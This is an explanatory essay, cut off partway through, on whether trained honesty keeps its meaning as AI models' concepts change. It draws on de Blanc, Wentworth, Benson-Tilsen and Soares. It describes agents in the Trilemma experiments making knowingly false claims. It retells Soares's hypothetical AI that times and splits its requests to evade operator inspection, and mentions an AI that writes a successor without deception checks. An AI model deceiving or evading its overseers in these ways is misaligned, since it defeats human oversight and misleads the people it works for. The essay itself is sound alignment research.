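# Whether a value such as honesty keeps its meaning as AI models grow more capable

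## What it means for a trained value to refer to a concept

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network adjusts its internal weights to predict a very large body of text, most of it by human writers, and picks up grammar, facts and a working grasp of human concepts. In post-training, the developers shape the model's conduct by showing it examples of good answers, having people or other models rate its answers, or rewarding it for finishing tasks. The weights shift towards whatever earned approval. Honesty is one of the values developers try to instil at this stage. The question is whether such a value still means what its trainers meant once the model, or its successor, understands the world in finer or different terms than they did.

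A model already has some grasp of honesty when post-training begins, because it has processed countless passages in which people accuse one another of lying, confess, bluff and keep their word. Post-training adds a preference for honest answers over dishonest ones. Developers openly rely on this earlier learning. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, spells out several parts of honesty, but for ethical words in general it relies on whatever they normally mean. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure* quotes the company's expectation that Claude's reasoning will draw on human concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training.

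An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and distinctions that a mind uses to model the world. A tax inspector's ontology includes deductible expenses, while a toddler's does not. *Constituting What Counts* argues that people and AI systems each build their own picture of what exists, and that these pictures do not automatically align. The *referent* of a concept is what it picks out in the world, which for honesty means the acts and dispositions that count as honest. A *pointer* is the link that makes a trained value depend on a concept in the model, so that the value favours whatever the concept picks out. Whether the model acts as its trainers wish therefore depends on two links, one from the value to the concept and one from the concept to the acts, and either can fail.

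The idea that an agent's goal is defined within its model of the world predates today's language models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that a goal written in terms of atoms may have no clear meaning for an agent that has since adopted quantum physics. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* separates the question of how a system's model of the world refers to a thing such as a paperclip at all from the question of how the system continues to refer to paperclips when that model changes.

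### The fuzzy edges of honesty

Honesty is a good test case because everyone uses the word but people still disagree about borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition of lying is universally accepted. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true.

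The traditional definition covers ordinary lies but excludes many other attempts to deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. By the traditional definition Mary has not lied, though she tried to deceive John, and some philosophers would still call her answer a lie. In an odder case, a double bluff, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, hoping Trofim will disbelieve him and conclude that he is going to Minsk.

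Disciplines disagree about whether leaving something out can be a lie. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, which rules out omissions. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* reports that psychologists count deliberate omission as one of four types of lie, along with outright lies, exaggerations and false details inside a true story. Laws also differ. *Truth and Deception* (2026) notes that perjury can depend on whether a statement is literally false, while other laws recognise that a statement can mislead through omission or selective emphasis.

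Hardly anyone blames a speaker for certain kinds of falsehood. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists jokes, metaphor, fiction, role play and plain error. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz makes an exception in his own code of honesty for bluffing in the board game Diplomacy, whose players have agreed to allow it. Anthropic exempts "performative assertions", which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view. The intention to deceive does not seem to fully explain which falsehoods people object to, because bald-faced lies seem to lack it. *Don't be deceived* discusses utterances so blatant that the speaker seems to have no hope of deceiving anyone, and people still feel that they are lies.

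False confidence may be the hardest case to classify. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, collect examples in which every word can be defended. Women may read in a leaflet that screening cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25 per cent, when the same data amount to one fewer death among 1,000 women. A health service may promise that exercise lowers the risk of early death by "up to" 30 per cent, the top of the range. Brown and de Barra call this middle ground non-honest, since the speaker need not be dishonest. Sincere error raises a related difficulty. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), linesmen who do their best sometimes mislead even a capable referee, who then honestly reports something untrue. Most people would still call the referee honest. Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*,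 agrees that such a speaker is honest but not that he is ideally so, because on his account ideal honesty requires that what is said be true.

Researchers and companies that judge AI conduct also define honesty and deception differently. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception in a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Under the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), confident language is acceptable if the model neither fabricates anything nor frames it misleadingly. Anthropic, which describes honesty more broadly, considers it a failing for a model to convey more confidence than it has, and forbids even a white lie about an unwanted gift. These texts serve different purposes and need not contradict one another, but training labels taken from one would teach a somewhat different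 honesty than labels taken from another.

### Four kinds of ontology change

An ontology change is a change in the distinctions a mind draws. Learning that a particular salesman lies is an ordinary change of belief, which adds a fact about him without changing those distinctions. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the term "ontological shift" only for larger changes, in which an agent starts or stops believing in a whole class of entities or radically changes its idea of what they are. Four kinds of change matter for a value such as honesty.

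A concept *splits* when a mind begins to use two concepts where it used one. "Honest" might split into "says nothing false" and "creates no false belief". The economics paper *Truth and Deception* models a sender who bears one cost for lying and a separate cost for deceiving, and finds that the two costs have opposing effects on communication. A higher cost of lying makes the sender less biased but the messages noisier, which leaves the receiver with a less precise belief. An AI model that has made the same split must attach the old value to one of the new concepts or to both in some proportion, and the proportion affects what it does.

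The *boundary* of a concept can also move while it remains a single concept. Suppose a model starts to classify the bare "25 per cent" in the screening leaflet as dishonest, though its trainers would have accepted it. The model still has a single concept of honesty, but fewer acts now count as honest.

*Replacement* is a deeper change, in which a concept with a different structure takes over the role of the old one. People judge honesty by whether a speaker said what she believed. An agent that holds probabilities may have no single belief to report, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists several ways it could interpret a simple question: as a request for a value it believes to be correct, its credence in the possible values, the expected value, or its best guess. The definition of honesty has to change accordingly. Such a model might replace the yes-or-no concept with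 a measure of how much closer each sentence would bring a listener's probabilities to its own. The old concept does not determine how high that measure must be for a sentence to count as honest.

With *disuse*, a model retains a concept but stops using it. Two AI agents that can inspect each other's complete records might coordinate without having to judge whether the other is sincere. Either could still define honesty on request, as a chemist can define phlogiston, but their plans would not depend on it. Honesty can also fall into disuse because a related concept does. Anthropic applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, so if a model stopped distinguishing sincere assertions from the rest of its output, those norms would have nothing to apply to.

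### A running example

In a hypothetical example, trainers label 1,000 dialogues as honest or dishonest and post-train a model on the labels. "Honest" has two *readings*, or ways of extending the concept to new cases. On the literal reading, an answer is honest if what it states is literally true. On the accurate-belief reading, it is honest if the speaker means to leave the listener with an accurate belief. The two readings agree on 980 of the dialogues, and the labels match them. They disagree on the other 20, which contain answers like Mary's. Ten of those labels match the literal reading and ten match the accurate-belief reading. Each reading therefore fits 990 of the 1,000 labels, so the score gives no reason to prefer either.

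A later, more capable model drafts sales letters, negotiates, and reports on its own progress to people who cannot check it. In 300 of the next 1,000 cases it meets, the two readings of honesty lead to different verdicts. Some of these cases resemble Mary's answer, which was true but misleading. In others, a statement is literally false but misleads no one, as when the encyclopedia's servant tells an unwelcome caller "Madam is not at home", knowing that the caller will understand that the visit is inconvenient. A model that takes honesty to mean literal truth must object to the servant's statement, while one that takes it to mean leaving people with accurate beliefs need not. Two models that differed only in their reading would have disagreed in 2 per cent of the training dialogues, but they disagree in 30 per cent of these new cases.

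More labels would help if the trainers knew in advance where the readings differ and agreed on how to label those cases. The even split makes it unclear whether they did. If the trainers always meant the accurate-belief reading, ten of their labels are mistakes. If they never considered the question, they may have had no intention for the labels to reflect.

### Three failures, and a miss at the start

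Suppose the trainers did intend honesty to mean leaving people with accurate beliefs, and the later model writes a sales letter that misleads even though every sentence in it is true. A value that was sound at first could have led to that letter in at least three ways.

**The referent changes.** The value still favours whatever the model's concept of honesty picks out, but the concept now picks out literal truth. If a user asks whether the letter is honest, the model will say yes, which is correct by its present concept.

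A trained value can remain tied to an outdated concept. Suppose post-training ties the value of honesty to an internal feature, a pattern of activity in the network that represents honesty at the time. Later training gives the model a better concept of honesty, which it uses to reason and plan, but the value still depends on the old pattern. If a user asks for a misleading letter, this model will say that the letter is misleading but write it anyway, because the old pattern doesn't respond to this kind of letter and so doesn't activate the trained aversion to dishonesty.

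**Other aims outweigh honesty.** The model recognises that the letter is misleading and the aversion is active, but the aim of closing the sale is stronger. From outside, this can look the same as a stale pointer, because in both cases the model correctly identifies the letter as misleading and still acts badly. A stale pointer needs to be attached to the concept the model now uses, whereas an outweighed value needs more weight or less pressure against it.

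*Trilemma* (2026) reports something close to outweighing. Its agents acted for an employee and could get what the employee wanted only by making a false or misleading claim, revealing a confidential reason, or refusing to explain. In one setting, 30 agents made false claims, and 21 of them had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false before sending it. When the experimenters added a paragraph to the instructions asking for honesty, 28 of 100 agents still made false claims, a difference that could be due to chance, although only 12 of the 28 acknowledged the falsehood first. The added paragraph was an instruction rather than a trained value, so the comparison doesn't show what more training would do.

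The same experiments suggest that outweighing may not remain a distinct category. In the main experiment, 18 of the 20 agents that had acknowledged a false claim argued away their doubt before sending it, and 12 of those 18 came to treat the claim as true. In these cases, the agent's judgement about one claim changed, but its concept of honesty may have stayed the same.

All three failures presuppose that the value once had the right target, but it may never have had it. Training might have attached the value to literal truth from the beginning, mismatching only ten of the 1,000 labels. Or it might have attached the value to "whatever the labellers will call honest", which could fit all 1,000 labels, better than either reading of honesty does. On the 300 dividing cases, a model that learned the literal reading at the start behaves exactly like one whose referent has moved, although nothing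 in it has changed. Testing the old model on the new cases would help tell the two apart. If the old model already calls the sales letter honest, training missed its target. If the old model calls the letter dishonest and the new one calls it honest, something has changed since. The old model may also give no steady answer, calling the letter honest under one wording of the question and dishonest under another, in which case it is unclear whether the value ever had a definite target to keep. Philosophers know this problem from vague terms and from terms that later split.

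### Three periods of survival

A claim that honesty survives needs a period attached, because evidence about one period says little about the others.

Within a single conversation or deployment, the model's weights usually stay fixed, but the context can change how the model interprets a value. A long role play might do this, as might a persistent user with a clever argument. Anthropic wants Claude's character and values to stay fundamentally stable across such contexts. The agents in *Trilemma* that argued their doubts away did so within one task, without retraining.

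Further training changes a model's weights. Training a finished model to write better code or close more sales may alter its concept of honesty, the value's pointer to that concept, or the strength of competing aims, even if none of the training examples are about honesty. A stale pointer would most naturally arise during this further training, because it requires an old feature and a newer concept to exist in the same network.

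Developers usually pretrain a new network for each model generation and train the value in again, so the new model does not inherit the old pointer. Only the labelled dialogues, written principles and trainers' habits of judgement carry over. In the running example, either reading fits 990 of the old labels, so the labels alone do not ensure that the new model learns the same reading as its predecessor. The trainers' target can also change. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution as its understanding deepens, so two generations of Claude might differ about the sales letter because the company had changed its mind about what honesty requires.

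## The view that the value loses its referent

A value trained into an AI may fail if the AI becomes capable enough to stop thinking in the concepts its developers used to define the value, even if the developers never change their minds about what the value requires. Researchers who expect this think that a capable AI would stop planning in terms of concepts such as honesty, though they do not usually think it would misunderstand what people mean by them. A value defined in those terms would then have no effect on what the AI does, or would apply to something its developers never had in mind.

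### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc analyzed this problem for agents with an explicit goal. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world as the agent's model describes it, and the agent picks the actions it expects to lead to high numbers. The function covers only the states of that model. If the agent changes its model, for example by giving up atoms for quantum physics, the function assigns no numbers to the states of the new model, and the agent cannot rank its plans until it has a translation between the two models. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

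One solution is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model of the world it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and an input such as a reward signal is only a proxy, which the agent may try to manipulate. For honesty, the same solution would define the value as whatever the labellers will call honest. That definition would survive many changes in the agent's ontology, but it isn't what the trainers wanted.

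His own proposal is to translate the goal, and he tries it on a very simple model. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor signal that depends on the new state. The whole model can be described by one table of probabilities for each action (T) and one table for the signals (A). The agent has an old model, whose tables are marked with the subscript 0, and a new one, whose tables are marked with the subscript 1.

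De Blanc looks for a translation, φ, that turns each state of the new model into a mixture of states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by the mixture. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. He also wants φ to be nearly one-to-one when the two models have nearly the same structure.

To find φ he looks at the same time for a translation ψ in the other direction, and tests how well each model can stand in for the other. (He writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, though it need not be a true inverse.) Start from a state of the new model. Translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back with ψ. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models swapped, and the two should also predict the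 same sensor signals. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q gives less probability to things that P considers likely. A program then searches for the φ and ψ that make this total as small as possible, where x runs over the agent's actions:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

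His example is an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four places, it can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation that de Blanc's program found in ten runs was this:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
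|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the rest. Only new place 5, the right end of the longer corridor, translates into old place 4, so the new goal gives 1 to that place and 0 to the rest. Most people would say this is the goal the agent should have.

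The example is an easy one for the method because the goal is at the one place that the agent's sensors identify as the right end. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 2 instead, the second row of the table would give the new values: 1 for new place 2, and 0.503 for the new middle place, which had no counterpart in the old model. The agent would count standing in the middle as about half a success. That half comes from the symmetry of the corridor. The reasons anybody had for wanting the agent in the second place could not affect it, since de Blanc requires that only structure affect the translation. A true but misleading answer like Mary's is similar to the middle place, in that a method of this kind might mark it as half honest without any trainer having thought so.

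The middle place also shows what the translation loses. De Blanc observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. That fairly describes trips that start in the old model, where old place 2 returns to itself with a probability of 0.851. But a trip that starts at the new middle place returns there with a probability of only 0.276, and each neighbour is a more likely endpoint. The translation also makes predictions less accurate. A step to the right from the middle place leads to new place 4 with certainty, but when the same step is run through the old model and back, it leads to new place 4 with a probability of 0.36 and to the right end with a probability of almost a half.

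De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says that it covers only a certain class of models, and admits that nobody could compute it for large ones. He leaves it to others to handle cases where the agent's sensors or motors change, the two models divide time differently, or the states are continuous. The method also needs a programmer who understands the starting model well enough to assign numbers to its states. Programmers can usually do this for a model they designed, but often can't for one that an agent has learned from experience. Language models don't meet this requirement, since nobody has ever specified honesty in one by assigning numbers to its states.

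A language model also differs from de Blanc's agent in that it always produces some output, whereas his agent stops and waits for a translation. If the concepts behind a trained value change, the value does not become undefined in any way an observer would notice, because the model still favors some acts and avoids others. In effect, it is using a translation that nobody chose or checked.

### Why better prediction may need different concepts

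The corridor agent changed its model because it had miscounted, but that doesn't settle whether a capable AI would have to change its model of something like honesty. The most general argument that it would is in the comments on John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the post to explain where he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists. He traces the disagreement to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds in the same environment come to use roughly the same concepts. Wentworth leans towards the hypothesis and gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right to reject it.

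Wentworth reasons that if the hypothesis fails, an AI that cares about keeping humans around will care about its own conception of "human", and will replace people with something that fits that conception but takes fewer resources. A translation between human concepts and the AI's might still exist, but it could be very long when written in the AI's terms. Training would then have to match a long and exact specification, and even a small error would give the AI a different concept.

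One commenter on the post gives a reason to expect the failure. A powerful AI will aim to predict things much more accurately than people can with their picture of the world. The commenter thinks human errors come from the concepts themselves, so the AI couldn't just keep those concepts and fill in missing facts. On this view, every model accurate enough for such an AI is either simple but unlike ours, or so complex that it is also unlike ours. The commenter compares people to a four-year-old who thinks the government does bad things because Evil people work in it, and that the solution is to replace them with Good people. An adult can follow this, and even predict what the child will say next, but would never run a country on it. Another commenter compares the situation to medicine. People in the nineteenth century sorted symptoms roughly into diseases, while a mind with a working model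 of the body and the immune system could explain the same symptoms from their causes and would have little use for the old categories.

The child's case also answers the objection that today's language models must have the concept of honesty because they discuss it fluently, and that a better model would have it more firmly. The commenter accepts that powerful AIs will understand people very well, but distinguishes predicting how acts score by human concepts from having a high score by those concepts as part of the AI's goal. Nearly any capable AI will do the first, because it is useful for predicting people, satisfying its trainers and manipulating them. The commenter thinks the second would require human concepts to be natural ones for the AI too. A model could therefore predict exactly which readers would call the sales letter dishonest and still treat "dishonest" only as a word those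 readers would apply to it.

This argument is a sketch, and its author marks two missing steps. The first is between the premise that an AI optimises well and the claim that its goals will be framed in its most accurate concepts. The second is between the claim that those concepts are alien and the conclusion that whatever scores highly by them is worthless to people. The first gap looks wider. A physicist who knows that a table is mostly empty space still thinks about plates and chairs when setting it for dinner, because these coarse concepts take little effort to use and are good enough. An AI with limited computing power has the same reason to plan with coarse concepts. Wentworth, who argues Yudkowsky's side for the sake of the discussion, replies that being able to use human concepts gives an AI no reason to use them when it has something that predicts better. He imagines an AI that models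 everything as quantum fields and talks to people by working out which sounds from its loudspeaker lead to the results it wants. Such a machine would need an absurd amount of computation, so the example shows only that competent conversation does not logically require human concepts.

Another objection applies to the more extreme versions of this view. One commenter points out that an AI with no access to human concepts could not read human science either. It would have to redo centuries of experiments, waiting for each one to run, while people could unplug it. An AI that understood human concepts well enough to use our science could probably grasp our values too. This is a good reason to doubt that any AI trained on human writing will be wholly alien, but it doesn't answer the argument from prediction error, which already assumes that the AI understands us. Yudkowsky himself, in a comment,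 expects some overlap on things like electrons and the largest differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals.

The same discussion considers what a value might refer to once its human referent is gone. Suppose the quantum-field machine is trained to match a human overseer's verdicts, and learns to predict them well. After deployment, nobody looks at most of its outputs, so for those outputs there is no actual verdict to predict. The machine then relies on whatever it learned in her place. This may be her beliefs, but it may equally be the sound waves in the part of the room where she sat, or the contents of the computer memory that held her verdicts. All of these matched her approval during training, but they diverge when she leaves.

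A sceptic in the discussion answered that engineers guard against this by holding back some data and testing on it. The sceptic added that training on vast amounts of English strongly pushes a model to connect its own concepts reliably to ordinary ones, and that failures would be obvious and would cost the company money. The reply was that held-back data come from the same source as the training data. The overseer gave the verdict on every item, so the test cannot include verdicts she never gave. In the running example, 100 dialogues held back at random from the original 1,000 would contain about two on which the readings of honesty differ. A model with either reading would match about 99 of the 100 labels and pass. The sceptic's point about English is stronger, because a model that has to predict English at every step has a use for English concepts that de Blanc's corridor agent never had.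 Experiments are needed to show how much this helps.

### Values that new ideas leave behind

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), doubts that a value separates cleanly enough from the concepts around it to stay fixed while they change. To like blueberries, he writes, a person has to know what blueberries are, which she does from having seen, picked and eaten them. Her liking therefore depends on her ability to refer to blueberries, which is spread across her eyes, hands and memory. A friendship is spread even more widely. It consists partly of noticing the friend in a crowd, having habits that go better with the friend there, and knowing what the friend is like. If all this knowledge were deleted, he suggests, any warmth felt on meeting the friend might soon fade, with nothing left to bring the two back together.

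If trained values are like this, then describing a value as a single pointer to a concept is too simple, and a change in how a model understands deception could alter the value without breaking any link. Benson-Tilsen draws his examples from human minds and concedes that a more cleanly built mind might keep its values separate from its knowledge. He does not try to settle in his essay whether a language model is built more cleanly than a person in this respect.

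Benson-Tilsen's account of reference makes the problem worse for any value that stays fixed. On his account, referring to a real thing means referring to it as it is, including what the mind has yet to learn about it, so reference has to take in new ideas as they arrive. His example is the value of having a parliament. Someone who holds this value wants a parliament to decide public questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The value specifies a procedure and leaves matters such as the budget to it.

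Such a value lasts only as long as the procedure can handle new developments. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a parliament that cannot understand a new technology powerful enough to shift power elsewhere. The parliament might seem to its members to be in full control, since it can deal with anything they bring before it. Meanwhile other interests use the technology, have no reason to hand control back, and eventually replace the parliament. Benson-Tilsen then supposes that the technology is a new way of thinking inside a single mind. Values that extend themselves through the new way of thinking take over from those that do not. The mind could try to ban the new way of thinking, but the part that enforced the ban would have to understand that thinking well enough to recognise it in disguise.

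A trained rule against stating falsehoods would easily become ineffective, because a model that learned to mislead through timing, selection or emphasis would never break it. A standing practice of asking what each act will lead other people to believe is more likely to remain effective, since it can cover methods of misleading that the model's makers had never seen. Benson-Tilsen's argument gives a reason why the rule would fail, which is that the model's other aims keep developing as it learns while the rule stays fixed. The argument does not show that trained honesty must resemble the rule more than the practice.

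A value that adapts as a model grows more capable can change its target. Benson-Tilsen describes *metavalues*, values that create or revise other values, often by interpreting what is already in the mind. A woman who concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing has found a new purpose in something she already had. A model that asked what its aversion to deception was for might arrive at a better version of what its trainers meant, or at a purpose that fits the aversion just as well but that they would reject. One of his examples is a mind that sees itself as a flawed attempt by its makers and treats its goals as stand-ins for something they have not managed to express. That interpretation would lead the model back towards what its trainers meant, but the aversion itself does not determine which interpretation the model adopts.

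### An aversion tied to one way of seeing a problem

The best-known version of this view about honesty is *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares wrote it after talking with researchers at large AI companies who seemed to him to be suggesting that just training AI not to deceive had a decent chance of working.

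His case rests on a story about an AI that developers have trained against deception until it has an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought resembling the first step of a deception. The AI designs experiments for a laboratory that people operate, and it notices that unusually long sets of instructions bring long delays. The delays occur because the operators stop to inspect long sets, but the AI cannot work this out because the mechanism shuts down thoughts about getting round an inspection. Another part of the AI detects only that some line of thought keeps stalling, and it tries a technique that has worked on many other problems, which is to restate the problem in abstract form and solve it there. The operators become points in a graph, weighted by how carefully each of them checks. A search through the graph produces a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so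 small requests first. The AI now has a way to avoid inspection, although it never had a thought that the mechanism could recognise.

Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real AI systems to think like this, but he does expect the same pattern. He argues that any mind able to do hard engineering needs general tools, such as looking at a problem from another angle, and that each tool is harmless and useful. By combining them, an AI can reach a result that its developers trained it to avoid, by a route that never arose in training.

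The argument needs two premises, which the story does not separate. The first is that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's aims. Soares insists that this is a fact about the world rather than a trait of the AI, and it would be equally true for an impatient human technician. This premise does not depend on ontology change. *Trilemma* put its agents in this position by design, and some of them made false claims, which required no change in their concepts.

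The other premise is that the aversion does not carry over. Training has linked it to certain ways of representing a situation, and the AI has begun to represent this situation differently. This premise does concern ontology change, but only a local and temporary kind. While the AI works on one problem, it uses a vocabulary that lacks the concept of deception, so the aversion has nothing to respond to. The concept itself is unchanged, and the AI could probably define the word as well as ever. The concept has only gone unused, which can happen without further training.

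Neither premise is much of a problem without the other. If deception brought no advantage, the aversion might still miss a deceptive plan, but nothing would steer the search towards such plans. If the aversion carried over, the AI would recognise a deceptive plan as deceptive, and would follow it only if some other aim outweighed honesty. Soares describes two ways to avoid the problem, one for each premise. Developers could build an AI for which the true answer to "should I deceive the operators?" is always no, so that thinking harder about the question would not lead it to deceive them. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that lets it find and exploit the advantage of deception. He thinks most optimists hope for the second, and that it would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than anyone has. It might mean approving in advance the domains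 in which the AI may think, and having people review each clever new combination of thoughts.

Soares argues that training the aversion on graphs as well might damage the AI's ability to play games or plan routes, because an abstract graph of a laboratory looks much like one of a board game or a delivery network. Training an AI to avoid obvious deception barely reduces its usefulness, whereas training it to avoid combining its tools in new ways would severely reduce it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train only against obvious deception. Soares infers that success with today's systems is weak evidence about more capable ones, because a young AI has few ways of reaching the benefits of deception except by thinking about deception directly. This makes his view hard to refute with evidence from current models, though it does predict that failures should start to appear on unfamiliar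 problems, in systems good at restating them.

In a footnote, Soares describes an extreme version of the problem, in which an AI that finds a task too hard might write a second AI to do it and leave out the machinery that detects and stops deception. Leaving something out of a program does not look like deceiving anybody, so nothing would trigger the first AI's aversion to deception.

The plan in the story is also a good test of what honesty means. The AI tells the operators nothing false; it sends real requests for real experiments and chooses when to send them. A model that had learned to value only literal truthfulness could carry out the whole plan without violating that value, and wouldn't need the abstract graph to obscure what it was doing. Soares needs the more elaborate story because he assumes training went well enough to give the AI an aversion to more than literal falsehoods.

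### Can the aversion follow the problem?

Critics of the essay have argued that deception would still be deception if an AI reasoned in a different vocabulary. One commenter calls it a relation between a system and a person. An AI can then treat it as a bad effect on the world, like a spill in the laboratory, and avoid it by ordinary planning. A plan that misleads the operators is deceptive whether the AI reached it through English sentences or through a graph.

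*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) reaches a similar position through an anecdote. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. He paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test and resume afterward. When he made the test harder to detect, they began to speed up at random, so some passed the test. No organism had thoughts about Ofria, so a search for deceptive thoughts would have found nothing. He solved the problem by tracking replication in the main simulation and removing, in real time, any organisms that replicated faster than their ancestors.

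The anecdote supports Soares on one point, which is that deception does not require deceptive thoughts. It also suggests a remedy, which is to aim at the outcome rather than the thoughts. The AI in Soares's story could have realised that it was misleading people. If its goals had included not deceiving them, the essay argues, noticing the deception would have been a question of capability, and a more capable AI would do better. The story supports this, because the graph contains an estimate of how carefully each operator checks. A plan that works by avoiding careful checks depends on a prediction that nobody will check, so the information needed to recognise the deception is already present.

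Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center raised a related point when he commented on Soares's draft. He thought the story showed an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares replied that the AI would understand them but not care, and that making an AI care deeply about something is the hard part. Xu also asked why the AI's nearest way around its aversion would be a graph rather than something far more mundane, and Soares granted that this was a fair question. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* in effect agrees with Soares about the difficulty, since it describes AI systems with the right goal as a small target that developers cannot hit by steering away from visible badness. The reply therefore refutes the claim that no aversion to deception could still apply when a problem is restated in new terms, but it does not show that training produces an aversion that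 would.

Another line of reply in the comments is about how a mind might regard its own aversion. The AI in the story treats its stalled thoughts as a fault to repair. A different AI might want to act with integrity and might endorse this want on reflection. It would then use its intelligence for honesty as well as for the experiments, look for subtle ways its plans might mislead, and be glad to find them early. One commenter imagines a firm whose partners will not break certain rules. Someone proposes treating the business as a path through a graph, letting a computer find the best path, and hiring contractors to follow it without asking what the steps involve. A partner objects that this is just a way around the rules. The partner can recognize this without a special detector for graphs, by understanding what the rules are for and wanting to keep them.

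The comments also sketch how a crude aversion might grow into such a wish. A child who burns a hand on a stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Wanting to touch the stove tends to lead to touching it, so the wanting becomes unpleasant too, and the child now has a preference about their own preferences. Penalties for deception might similarly give a model an aversion to deceiving, and then to wanting to deceive.

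A commenter who shares much of Soares's outlook replied that deceiving someone, unlike touching a stove, is not one simple event. Training would penalise the simple signs of deception that developers had managed to specify, leaving the AI with a set of flinches. To turn these into a considered wish to avoid deception, the AI would have to work out what they had in common, much as the AI in the story investigates its stalled thoughts. By then it would also have aims of its own that the flinches obstruct, and it would be more likely to work around them than to learn from them.

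The defender of the stove example argued that honesty and inventing new technology get in each other's way, so an AI with both aims might as easily weaken either one. Competing aims can also coexist. Suppose that an agent's utility is log A + log B, where A is its progress on technology and B is its honesty, and that each is proportional to the effort it receives. The agent does best by dividing its effort equally. As either quantity approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no gain in the other could make up for abandoning it. If the agent considered rewriting itself to drop one aim, it would judge the change by its present utility and refuse. The example shows that a stable balance is possible, but it assumes that B is a fixed quantity, so it does not address what "honesty" will refer to once the agent's concepts have changed.

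The two sides disagreed less on that question than their tone suggests. The defender would say only "maybe, maybe not" about whether penalties would make an AI want to be honest and endorse that wish, and saw a weakness in the method. If deception is unpleasant to think about, then so is checking whether a plan is deceptive, and a mind may avoid checking, just as people avoid looking for reasons they might be wrong. Rewarding honest conduct might work better than punishing deceit. A learned concept may also lose its clear meaning as the AI discovers more, which Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, calls model splintering. The defender had no plan for that case beyond hoping that the AI would settle on something good.

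Soares's ally gave a further reason to expect the flinches to lose. The ally argued that there are astronomically many possible categories, and that a realistic amount of training data can pick out only those a learner already favours. "Invent this technology" names a concrete goal, whereas "do not deceive" rules out an enormous variety of acts, and people cannot agree on a definition of deception. The ally compared the category to a very spiky shape, since a learner may capture most of the volume and still miss many of the spikes. Ten times as many examples would not help if they all came from the same narrow range of situations.

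Another commenter objected that the argument proves too much, since nobody can define poetry either, yet language models learned to write it without a definition. The ally replied that models learned poetry by predicting text, whereas developers have to train honesty as an aim in itself. This reply is weaker than it looks, because models learn the *concept* of deception from the same text, and post-training only has to attach a value to it. The ally also argued, more convincingly, that two systems can disagree harmlessly about whether a piece of unmetered prose is a poem, but will act differently if they disagree about whether a plan is deceptive, and that an AI under pressure to get results will tend to find the cases where its own concept is the more permissive one.

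## The view that capable minds converge on the same concepts

John Wentworth thinks that the structure of the world makes some concepts far more useful than others, and that people already have many of the useful ones, so a more capable mind would tend to arrive at roughly the same set. He therefore disagrees, for most concepts, with the argument from prediction error, which assumes that a mind has to abandon human concepts to predict the world better. If this natural abstraction hypothesis holds for honesty, a model's successors will still have a concept that refers to the same thing, and developers will have something stable to attach the value to.

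### Why the world might favour some concepts

Wentworth thinks of an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters to parts far away. A litre of air contains a huge number of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but predicting how fast the air will melt an ice cube takes only a few numbers, most importantly temperature. Collisions between the molecules scramble the other details before they can affect anything far away.

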